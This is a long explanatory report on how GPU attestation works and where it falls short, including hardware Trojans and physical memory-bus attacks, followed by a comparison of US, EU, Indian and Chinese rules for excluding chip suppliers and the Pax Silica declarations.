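The process starts in the factory, where each chip receives a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. The H100 stores its private key in fuses, tiny links that nobody can restore once the factory burns them, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read the key. NVIDIA signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

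When the chip powers up, a small program in read-only memory runs first. This program and the circuitry it depends on form the root of trust, the part that must work correctly for all the other checks to be valid. Before starting the next piece of firmware, the program computes that firmware's hash, called a measurement, and stores it where later code can't alter it. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next. Malicious firmware therefore can't erase the record of its own loading.

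To check the device, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The device returns its measurements and the nonce in a signed reply. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good reply, change the firmware and send the old reply again. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that the maker publishes for approved firmware.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), better known as RFC 9334, gives the participants names that most of the industry can share. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued it as an informational document, not a formal standard. The device is the attester. A verifier judges its evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to send the device confidential data. An endorser, usually the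 manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce sound evidence.

A nonce shows that the device signed its reply recently, but the measurements may be much older. A server that started in March may answer a June challenge with hashes from March. An attacker who took over the running software in April, without a restart, might leave those hashes unchanged. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say that hardware prevents changes to a GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. NVIDIA still recommends regular attestation, which would catch altered firmware that loaded at a later restart.

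### One exchange with a GPU server

Suppose a hospital rents a GPU server to run an AI model on patient records. It encrypts the records and will send the decryption key only if the server passes attestation. The hospital is the relying party. The server contains two attesters, because its CPU (the general-purpose processor) and its GPU each sign their own evidence.

The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the cloud company's software can't read it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim of such technology as separating the cloud company that runs the chip, the vendor that secures it and the customer that controls the data.

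The CPU's signed report lets the hospital check which software started in the virtual machine. Verifier software inside that machine then checks the GPU. On the H100, the exchange that Gu and colleagues traced goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. They link the key that signs the GPU's reports to its fused key, and the fused key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a corrupted driver supplies a false one.
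2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It obtains the GPU's signed report, which has 64 records. Each contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.
5. It compares the two sets of hashes.

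If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state, and the hospital can release its key. The GPU signs the report with a key separate from its fused key. It derives this signing key from a fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware, so changing that firmware would also change the signing key.

Blackwell GPUs work in much the same way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks an Intel CPU's report together with the GPU's, and how the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. Blackwell can also encrypt traffic between GPUs in the same server, which Hopper, the H100's generation, leaves unencrypted. This matters for AI models too large for one GPU.

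A GPU can fail a check even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA found that some genuine Hopper GPUs could fail because the company had permanently switched off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the GPU's measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values as legitimate. Since a verifier can't simply ignore mismatches, somebody has to keep the reference values up to date so that it doesn't reject sound hardware.

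### Standards and products in 2026

A server's components also need a way to check one another. Many use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), in which one component requests certificates and signed measurements from another. The two can also agree on keys to encrypt their traffic. In the hospital's server, NVIDIA's driver on the CPU side would open an SPDM session with firmware in the GPU.

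Version 1.4 of the industry group DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is the first with algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, according to the security company PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made SPDM an international standard in February 2026. Products don't have to use the newest version. For example, *SPDM*, from the open firmware project OpenPRoT, sets version 1.2 as its baseline.

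SPDM lets a component deliver its measurements but doesn't determine which measurements are acceptable. CoRIM, a common format for reference values, was still a draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. IETF's *EAT DA* (2026), a draft from June, proposes a common format for evidence from devices attached to confidential virtual machines. Until vendors settle on such formats, anyone who writes a verifier for mixed equipment will probably have to handle several.

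Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip designers can build into their own processors. It gives a chip an identity, measures its firmware at start-up and signs those measurements. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies, which decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. According to CHIPS Alliance, the 2.1 release adds cryptography meant to resist quantum attacks and a way for a chip's owner to endorse the code it runs. The analyst firm ABI Research reports in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that cloud companies increasingly use Caliptra.

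NVIDIA's role in the Caliptra project doesn't mean that its current GPUs contain it. Gu and colleagues describe the H100 as relying on NVIDIA's own security processors, sometimes alongside a separate Microchip controller.

GPU attestation is already a commercial service. NVIDIA runs a cloud verifier that checks a GPU's evidence and returns a signed result, which the customer can show to others. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result's contents, including the nonce and an overall pass or fail. Intel offers a verifier for servers that combine its CPUs with NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA has also extended attestation to its BlueField-3 network processors, according to *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

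### Who stands behind the signature

NVIDIA advertises its attestation services as a way to "Establish Absolute Trust" in GPU infrastructure. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish more carefully between trust and trustworthiness. A passing attestation result gives a customer evidence about a GPU only if several companies have done their jobs honestly and well. The last column lists inferences from what each party controls.

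| Job | Who does it for a B300 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design and make the root of trust | NVIDIA designs it and TSMC makes the silicon | Hidden circuitry signs false measurements |
| Issue keys and certificates | NVIDIA, with any company that loads keys for it | A fake device gets a certificate, or someone copies a key |
| Publish reference values | NVIDIA | The approved list includes harmful firmware |
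| Verify the evidence | NVIDIA's service, or software the customer runs | A device that should fail gets a pass |

Keys need protection before the chip leaves the factory. If the maker generates a key outside the chip, someone could copy it before it reaches the chip. Encrypting it in transit requires another key, which someone must have installed securely beforehand. If the chip generates its own key, the private key never has to leave it. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone still has to protect the public key on its way to the certifier, or an attacker could substitute another and get that certified. Rekhi and colleagues' "provisioning" stage therefore matters even to a customer who checks every reply.

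A customer can run the verifier locally instead of relying on NVIDIA's verdict, but the software still depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. Another company's verifier may not add much independence either. Intel checks the evidence from its own CPU but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's answer in its signed result, so the customer still has only NVIDIA's judgement about the GPU.

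These services also give NVIDIA some control and information after the sale. The company said customers would need an account and an access key from 15 August 2025. According to its privacy notice, it collects each GPU's unique identity and the customer's IP address. Export officials may welcome that record more than foreign buyers do.

### What a matching hash leaves out

A valid reply is good evidence against some failures that worry buyers. A counterfeit GPU without a certified key can't produce one. If an integrator loaded altered firmware that the GPU measures, the hash should differ from NVIDIA's. But a used B300 sold as new still has its genuine key and may run approved firmware, so it could pass.

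Attestation also can't rule out a hardware Trojan, because the verifier receives hashes of code and configuration, none of which describes the transistors. If someone added a circuit that leaks data from the GPU's arithmetic units, the firmware and settings would be unchanged, so all 64 records could still match.

A Trojan in the root of trust would be worse, because it could report the approved hashes whatever firmware was running, and no earlier layer measures the root. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust as components that, in most cases, an endorser has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In practice, the buyer has to rely on the maker's assurance about the circuit that the other evidence depends on.

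Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a server's operator implicitly trusts hardware vendors to have done "the right thing", and that attestation confirms that they did. This is fair if it means that a device is authentic and runs the expected firmware, but it can't extend to the circuit design, because NVIDIA designed the circuit that produces the evidence. They also say that vendors' methods give customers confidence that they could detect any meaningful modification made to the hardware during shipping. Confidence that they could detect a change inside the package would have to come from some other inspection.

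A matching firmware hash shows that a GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA published, but not what that firmware does. David Reber of NVIDIA writes in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs contain none of these. A customer who doubts his statement would need someone to examine the code and the chip.

### When the operator can open the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections that make attestation credible. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used inexpensive equipment to attack protected cloud servers, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked newer Intel and AMD systems. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the second attack also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because NVIDIA relies on the CPU's confidential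 virtual machine. A customer could see a passing attestation result while the work ran without the promised protection.

The CPU makers replied that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. However, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD released updates for a different flaw in December 2025, even though that attack also required physical access and fell outside its threat model.

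NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and excludes only sophisticated attacks. But it leaves the protection of data in the server's main memory to the CPU makers. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's list of goals may therefore expect more protection than the whole server can provide.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, argues that the 2025 attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. It explains that the model distrusts whoever manages the server's software but trusts whoever hosts the machine not to attack the silicon. Usually one cloud company does both. The distinction is still useful because a remote intruder, or an administrator without access to the machine room, may control the software but not the hardware. It protects customers much less if the company's management has decided to cheat.

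*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) calls for threat models to include physical access. Until products' threat models include it, customers can ask where a machine is as well as what it is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, and notes that guarded data centres better resist physical attacks. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested a similar arrangement, in which an owner vouches only for devices it owns. The hospital could then reject a genuine GPU that wasn't on its cloud company's list.

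That approach works when the hospital trusts the company to guard its building, but it doesn't help a government that suspects the company itself. The company can work on the machine without witnesses, so a valid reply from the hardware is weak evidence that it still behaves as the maker intended. A location check signed by the same hardware would have the same weakness. NVIDIA can revoke a compromised certificate, but only after someone discovers the compromise. A government that relied on attestation alone would in effect be trusting the company not to attack the hardware, so it would also need to inspect or control the site.

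Physically securing the servers isn't always enough either. Researchers at a 2026 security conference showed that a malicious cloud host could forge attestation reports on some AMD servers without physical access, Tom's Hardware reports.

### Open designs and outside review

Gu and colleagues' study of NVIDIA's H100 GPU shows how much a closed design can hide from reviewers. They had to infer what the GPU's security processors do from patents, driver code and messages between components. In confidential mode, the host could still read values from 1,042 register fields, which hold settings and status information. NVIDIA hadn't documented these fields, so the team couldn't tell whether any posed a risk. The team also couldn't determine how well the system protected one major data path, because the software that handles it is closed.

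Outside experts find serious mistakes when they can study a product. Google researchers discovered a flaw in AMD's checks on microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. According to the researchers, the flaw arose because several generations of AMD chips used an example key from a public NIST document (Bryant, 2026, *Breaking the Root of Trust*). If the design had been open, someone could have recognised the key before the chips went on sale. AMD fixed the flaw and says that attestation lets a customer's virtual machine confirm that its server has the fix.

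Bryant works for Intel and uses the comparison to promote its internal testing. He reports that Intel's own researchers found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities the company fixed in 2024. This may reflect thorough internal work, but it could also mean that outsiders couldn't see enough to find much. He adds that outsiders have found no way to break confidential computing on Intel's latest platforms. The Georgia Tech and Purdue attack had covered Intel's Xeon 6 processors seven months earlier, so this claim holds only if physical attacks don't count.

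Open roots of trust would make some of this review easier. Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, and the several companies that share it have a reason to look for errors. Google announced in March 2026 that commercially available Chromebooks contained OpenTitan, its own open design, in a chip produced by Nuvoton (*OpenTitan shipping in production*). Google calls it the first open-source silicon root of trust. Its use in Chromebooks shows that an open design can reach ordinary customers, but is little evidence of how one would perform in a GPU server.

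Publishing firmware source code can also reduce reliance on the maker's reference values. A buyer who can compile the code into exactly the same file as the maker's can compute the expected hash without asking the maker. An independent laboratory could do this for many buyers and sign a list of the versions it had reviewed. RFC 9334 allows this, since the publisher of reference values is typically a manufacturer but doesn't have to be. For closed firmware, the maker would have to give the laboratory its source code and build tools, and buyers would have to trust the laboratory's competence. The device would also have to accept a version the laboratory had approved, even if the maker had released a newer one.

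Neither kind of review shows that the factory built the published circuit. Nuvoton or its foundry could alter an OpenTitan chip, and TSMC could alter a Caliptra block inside a GPU. An open design gives inspectors a file to compare the chip against, which buyers of closed chips usually lack. A separate security chip could also be small and use an older manufacturing process, which would make it possible to inspect with the microscope methods that Puschner and colleagues tested. Inspecting samples of such a chip would make the root of trust more trustworthy, but a Trojan in the GPU itself could still go unnoticed.

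## On what grounds do governments exclude chip suppliers?

Testing a chip, tracing its history and checking its firmware all take work, and none can rule out every problem in a product like the B300. Governments often refuse instead to buy from particular companies, regardless of what tests of their chips show. They disagree about what should count against a supplier. American law bans three Chinese companies by name, while European rules are based on what a supplier's home state could force it to do. Chinese officials also worry that a foreign government could order a supplier to stop deliveries.

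### The American ban on three Chinese makers

Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, China's largest foundry; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers; and Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp (YMTC), which makes flash memory for storage. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. It covers chips that these companies or their affiliates design, produce or provide, including chips that an American firm designs and hires SMIC to make.

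The secretary of defence or the secretary of commerce can extend the ban to a company by determining that it is "owned or controlled by, or otherwise connected to" the government of a country of concern. Either secretary must first consult the director of national intelligence or the director of the FBI. The countries of concern are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and the commerce secretary can name more. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog, reported in February 2026 that officials had not yet added any company.

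Under this test, officials can exclude a company because of its connections, without showing that anyone has tampered with its chips. The definition sets no minimum for "connected", so a research contract with a ministry might be enough.

The Federal Acquisition Regulatory (FAR) Council, the group of agencies that writes the government's purchasing rules, set out the details of the ban in a proposed rule. The FAR Council (2026) justifies the ban mainly on the grounds that an adversary has many chances to hide a backdoor or malicious firmware in a chip during production, and that either is hard to find once the chip is inside a product. It adds that an adversary could interrupt supply. These arguments concern possible harms, and whether a supplier's country predicts actual tampering or supply interruptions is a separate question.

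Under the ban, an agency may not buy a product or service that includes a chip from a banned company. For critical systems, such as those for weapons or intelligence, it also may not buy equipment that uses another product containing such a chip. The council's example is a ground station that controls a drone. Even if the station contains no banned chips, the agency can't buy it for a critical system if the drone contains one.

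The ban applies even to purchases below $15,000. Agencies may keep and repair equipment they already have. The exemption for most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, does not include commercial IT services, so the ban would probably apply when an agency rents AI computing power.

A B300 should pass, because none of the banned companies makes its processor dies or memory. The server around it is harder to clear because it also contains storage drives, power controllers and many other parts with small chips that don't need an advanced process, and Chinese companies make plenty of those chips. A company selling AI servers to a government laboratory would have to ask mainly about the cheapest parts.

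An agency that has no alternative to a banned supplier can sometimes keep buying from it for a while. Commercial products with no alternative are exempt from the ban until 23 December 2028. The head of an agency can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time, after finding that no compliant product is available at a tolerable price and that the waiver won't endanger critical national security interests.

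### What a contractor has to find out

Before bidding for a contract, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own products. It would work out which of them contain chips, then try to find out who made the chips, for example from manufacturers' websites or commercial tracing tools. If gaps remained, it would have to require its direct suppliers to make their own inquiries and certify the results, and they might have to ask their suppliers in turn. The bidder would then certify to the government that it had inquired and would not supply any banned chips except those it disclosed.

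The inquiry doesn't have to include an outside audit. A company acting in good faith may rely on a supplier's certificate unless it notices a discrepancy or has another reason to doubt it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), the burden is still heavier than under comparable federal bans, which don't make contractors require their suppliers to inquire as well.

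A contractor must also report in writing within 72 hours if it learns, or has reason to suspect, that it has supplied an undisclosed banned chip. Section 5949 allows up to 60 days for notices about critical systems. The council chose the shorter limit and applied it to all electronics, arguing that agencies can prevent more harm if they hear early and that other federal security rules set similar deadlines. Three days is too short to trace a part through several suppliers, but the contractor only has to report what it knows by then.

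A "safe harbour" makes it less risky for contractors to report banned chips. If another company made the product, a contractor that reports the chips on time faces no civil liability because of the report, and agencies can't use the report to declare the contractor unfit for future contracts. A contractor that made or assembled the product itself gets this protection only if it makes a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips. The protection is sensible because officials would rarely discover these chips unless a company told them.

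The Commerce Department will publish a list of any companies that officials add to the ban. It is also considering a second list, of organisations that have certified their own products as free of banned chips. A contractor with no reason to doubt an entry could rely on it without asking further questions, which would save a popular supplier from answering the same question thousands of times. But the proposal doesn't provide for anyone to check what companies certify about themselves, and people could easily mistake an entry for government approval because it appears on a government website.

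Private buyers may also benefit, because some chip designers in the government's supply chain buy from the banned companies and would have to tell their other customers when a product includes those companies' chips. The proposal doesn't specify how, and a notice on a website might be enough.

The rule does not appear to be final. The council took comments on its proposal until 20 April 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* (2026), written before then, gives no date for a final version. The rule's deadlines and certificates could still change, but Congress set the date the ban starts, so contractors have little reason to wait.

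### What the certificates are worth

Suppose a company sells a B300 server to a government laboratory, and the server's main board carries a small power-control chip. The seller doesn't know which foundry made the chip, so it asks the board maker, which asks its distributor, which asks the firm that designed the chip. The designer knows because it pays the foundry. It certifies that no banned company was involved, and the distributor, the board maker and the seller each issue their own certificate.

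Four companies have now signed, but only the designer had first-hand knowledge, and the others repeated its answer. If the designer was mistaken or lied, all four certificates are wrong. Even if the designer is honest, they can be wrong because the distributor may have filled part of the order with grey-market chips that the designer doesn't know about. An honest designer's certificate may also be wrong for some batches if it uses two foundries for the same chip.

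The seller also doesn't learn which company made the chip, because the certificate only rules out the banned ones. If officials later ban another foundry, nobody can use the old certificates to find its chips, and every company in the chain has to ask its suppliers again. A hardware bill of materials, which lists each component and its maker, would let the seller search its own records instead. The FAR Council considered requiring one but decided against it, because few electronics companies use them and the requirement would raise costs. It may reconsider if they become more common.

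The council's cost estimates suggest that it expects limited inquiries. It assumes that 45,900 prime contractors and 229,500 suppliers, five for each contractor, will make inquiries. It expects the suppliers to spend $87.2 million a year in total, or $380 each, and the contractors to spend about $1,120 each in the first year. These sums would pay for some searching and letter-writing, but not for tracing hundreds of parts to their factories. In all, the council expects the rule to cost companies and the government $1.86 billion over ten years.

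Nobody knows how many banned chips the inquiries will find. The council assumes that 5% of the companies, including suppliers, will have something to disclose. That would be 13,770 companies, but the council gives the number as 2,295, which is 5% of the prime contractors alone. Replacing parts could therefore take more work than the council expects.

The certificates still have some value. They make companies ask questions that many have never asked, and a company that skips its inquiry or hides what it knows could be liable. Agencies could also check some of the answers, because a laboratory can identify a chip's manufacturer much more easily than it can find a hardware Trojan. In 2023, for example, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made its processor. Opening a small sample of delivered parts would show whether the certificates were accurate,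 though not whether the permitted manufacturers' chips were sound.

### Excluding a single supplier

Other US laws let officials exclude an individual company as a "supply-chain risk". The law for military systems defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic, an American AI company, after a dispute over the company's request for assurances that its models would not be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The law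 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the appeals court's ruling still stood.

### What a home state could demand

European governments developed their criteria for mobile-phone networks before applying them more widely. In May 2019, officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague to discuss the security of 5G mobile networks. The chair's statement, known as the Prague Proposals, has no legal force and names no company. It recommends that governments consider how far another state could influence a supplier, partly by looking at how that state is governed and whether they lack agreements with it on cybersecurity or data protection. It also recommends transparency about suppliers' ownership and attention to any past misconduct.

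EU member states made similar criteria more specific in a joint assessment of 5G risks, published in October 2019. Its signs of a risky supplier include close links to a foreign government, the company's ownership structure, and home-country laws without democratic or judicial checks. It also covers the quality of a supplier's products, its security practices and its ability to keep delivering.

A company that makes excellent equipment can still count as high-risk if no court in its home country could protect it from a secret government order. Critics of Chinese suppliers often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The argument doesn't depend on the company's intentions, since even honest managers may have no lawful way to refuse.

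The EU's 5G toolbox followed in January 2020. It recommends that member states restrict high-risk suppliers and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of a network, but it leaves the decisions to each state. In June 2023, the European Commission judged Huawei and ZTE to be materially riskier than other 5G suppliers. By then, only ten member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. A country could therefore exclude a supplier as too risky while a neighbour with a connected network accepted it.

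The toolbox also treats dependence on a single supplier as a risk in itself and advises operators to use several. For AI chips, this advice would discourage dependence on NVIDIA and TSMC, although both are based in places European governments regard as friendly. Few data-centre operators could follow it while alternatives are scarce.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make the approach binding and extend it beyond telecoms. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern on non-technical grounds. One ground is a law that makes companies report security flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, since an intelligence service could use the flaws before the maker fixes them. Other grounds are a lack of independent courts and evidence of hostile cyber operations from the country's territory.

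The EU could then restrict suppliers from that country or under its control in 18 critical sectors. These include digital infrastructure, so the restrictions could reach data centres that run AI chips. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove listed suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, some of which have long resisted giving up national decisions about security.

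The proposal moves the main judgement from the company to the country. Under the toolbox, a supplier could argue that its ownership and practices made it safe, but under the new system a supplier in a designated country would need an exemption because of where it is based. This is faster and more consistent than judging each company separately, but it gives suppliers in those countries less reason to be careful.

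### India's approvals

India approves the suppliers that telecoms operators may use, rather than only banning some. Under a national security directive that took effect in June 2021, mobile and internet operators may connect new equipment only if it is a "trusted product" from a "trusted source". The operator tells the national cybersecurity coordinator's office what it wants to buy and from whom. The vendor then supplies information about itself and the makers of critical components, so the review also covers chip makers. A committee under the deputy national security adviser decides. Like the American ban, the directive doesn't require operators to replace equipment already in use.

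The government's public description of the scheme explains the procedure but not the criteria. Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for a supplier to tailor its paperwork to them. But a supplier that fails may not know what to improve, and outsiders can't tell whether officials found a technical fault or objected to the supplier's nationality.

Other Indian policies openly take nationality into account. In July 2020, weeks after a deadly clash on its border with China, India required companies from any country sharing its land border to register and obtain political and security clearance before bidding for public contracts. The order names no country, but China is the only such neighbour with a large electronics industry. India also uses technical tests. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code to approved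 laboratories.

Approving suppliers in advance protects a buyer from companies that officials have never heard of. A ban like Section 5949 allows such companies until somebody notices them, although it also covers affiliates and successors, which makes it harder for a banned company to return under a new name. However, advance approval delays every new supplier, including the sound ones, and officials need enough staff and expertise to judge them all.

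### China's case against American chips

Chinese officials argue that dependence on American chips is dangerous because the US government could make a company add hidden functions or stop it from delivering. China has a good deal of evidence for the second danger, since the US has repeatedly restricted sales to Chinese companies.

China's cybersecurity review rules, in force in their current form since February 2022, cover purchases by operators of critical infrastructure such as telecoms and energy networks. Reviewers consider whether a product could let someone control or disrupt those systems. They also consider how open and transparent the product is, whether it has more than one source, whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt its supply, and whether the supplier complies with Chinese law.

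In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened such a review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker. On 21 May it announced that Micron's products had serious security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It said the review was necessary for national security and that China welcomed foreign companies that obeyed its laws. It published no technical details. The US Commerce Department replied that the restrictions had no basis in fact.

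China's review of Micron began less than six months after the US sharply restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and many foreign analysts saw it as retaliation. Without technical details, nobody outside the review can judge whether Micron's products contained unusual flaws. The worry about supply, which doesn't depend on any defect in the chips, was more credible because Washington had just shown that it would cut off Chinese customers.

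In December 2024, after another round of American export restrictions, four Chinese industry associations said American chips were no longer safe or reliable and urged their members to buy them with caution. The associations had reason to question whether deliveries would be reliable, but they published no evidence that the chips themselves had become less safe.

On 31 July 2025, the CAC questioned NVIDIA about the H20, an accelerator it had designed for China to stay within American export limits. The regulator pointed out that members of the US Congress wanted exported AI chips to contain location tracking, and that American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It asked the company to explain any backdoor risks and submit evidence. NVIDIA answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely, and David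 Reber published his denial within days.

The regulator's announcement contained no test result from an H20, so it isn't evidence that the chip had a backdoor. But it was reasonable for the regulator to ask, because American politicians had publicly proposed making NVIDIA add a function that many Chinese customers wouldn't want, and a company can't ignore its own country's laws. European governments use the same reasoning about Huawei, which couldn't refuse an order from Beijing. NVIDIA's denial covers the chips it has already sold, but the company can't promise what a future American law will require.

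China also keeps lists of approved products. In December 2023 a state evaluation centre published its first results for "secure and reliable" processors and operating systems. The list included 18 processors, all from Chinese companies. Government bodies then received instructions to require "secure and reliable" processors and systems when they buy computers, which in effect steers them away from Intel and AMD. According to press reports, applicants have to submit their development documents and code, and the centre weighs heavily how much of the design and production takes place in China.

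Officials can look for hidden functions in the code that companies hand over, so the lists do more than favor local companies. But national origin is only a rough guide to a chip's content. Two of the companies on the first list, Hygon and Zhaoxin, built their processors on technology from AMD and from VIA, a Taiwanese company. The lists establish more clearly that a Chinese company now controls the product, so a foreign government would find it harder to give that company orders. Foreign factories, tools and equipment could still be a weak point.

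### The criteria compared

The table covers only published rules, and officials may weigh other things in private. "Not published" means India has not said whether the criterion counts in its telecoms approvals.

| Ground | United States (Section 5949) | European Union | India (telecoms) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Decisive for the three makers' affiliates; state ownership or other ties can add more | One factor in the toolbox; could be decisive under the 2026 proposal | Vendor information required; weight not published | Approved lists favour companies that design and produce in China |
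| Legal compulsion by a home state | Implied by the list of countries, with no separate test | Central | Not published | Central to the questioning of NVIDIA |
| Technical quality | No test | Product quality and security practices count in the toolbox | Separate testing rules for some equipment | Security reviews and evaluations, with few details published |
| Transparency | Certificates, but no bill of materials | Control over the supplier's own supply chain counts | Makers of critical components disclosed to officials | Openness counts in reviews; approved lists require documents and code |
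| Record | No finding of past misconduct needed | Hostile cyber operations count against a country under the 2026 proposal | Not published | Compliance with Chinese law counts |
| Dependence on one source | Can justify an exemption or waiver | A risk to reduce by using several suppliers | Not published | A major concern, especially if politics could interrupt supply |

Section 5949 depends least on the product itself. A banned company could open its factory to inspection and publish its designs and still be banned, because the definition doesn't mention the quality of its chips. This makes the ban easy to apply, and suits a government that thinks inspection would miss a well-hidden backdoor. But it also gives banned companies no incentive to make their chips more secure.

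The governments disagree more about dependence on one source than about ownership. An American agency can use such dependence as a reason to buy from a banned company. In Europe and China, it is a reason to look for another supplier, even if the current one has done nothing wrong. The positions differ partly because the US is home to the leading designers of AI chips, so it has less to fear from a foreign government ordering a halt to sales.

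### What Pax Silica commits a country to

Governments also apply the word "trusted" to one another. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. The European Commission announced in June 2026 that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

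The declaration, attached to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), mostly states what the signatories believe, encourage or seek. They want fewer "excessive dependencies" and more business with reliable suppliers that follow fair market practices. They consider it important to cooperate on enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology, and they intend to strengthen cooperation on security. No clause requires a signatory to ban a supplier, change its export rules or spend money.

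The declaration's most concrete promise is that signatories will "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner, specify who decides which partners qualify, or provide a way to complain if access isn't provided. It also doesn't name China, and a signatory could continue to buy SMIC's chips without breaking any specific undertaking.

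The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before the EU signed, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that creates no new instruments. It interprets the initiative mainly as a political message that allies belong to the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis, while other countries are clients who may buy chips on terms set by the US. This is a plausible account of what American officials want, but the declaration contains no such order of priority. Whether a country signed is also a poor measure of its importance to the supply chain, since Taiwan, where TSMC is based, was only a guest at the launch.

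Joining Pax Silica may still bring practical benefits. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that signatories will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. However, foreign companies apparently cannot join the consortia that sell AI technology packages under a related American export programme, which makes that programme less attractive to partners with industries of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the promise of access had no licensing requirements attached yet, and compared this with an earlier American rule on the spread of AI chips, which Washington rescinded in May 2025. Signing doesn't replace an export licence where American rules require one.

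Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics call the initiative unfocused and US-centred, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its broad membership makes a common standard for suppliers difficult. India, the EU and the US have all signed, and each already judges suppliers differently. The United Arab Emirates has also signed, though the Carnegie Endowment points to concern that it is increasingly working with China on AI.

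In November 2026, a smaller group of ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). The signatories are the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as stronger action against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, which addresses diversion more directly than the first declaration did. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the signatories plan five working groups to coordinate the protection of technology and infrastructure, but the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Each country therefore still decides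 for itself which chip suppliers to exclude.

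## Do country and ownership predict compromised products?

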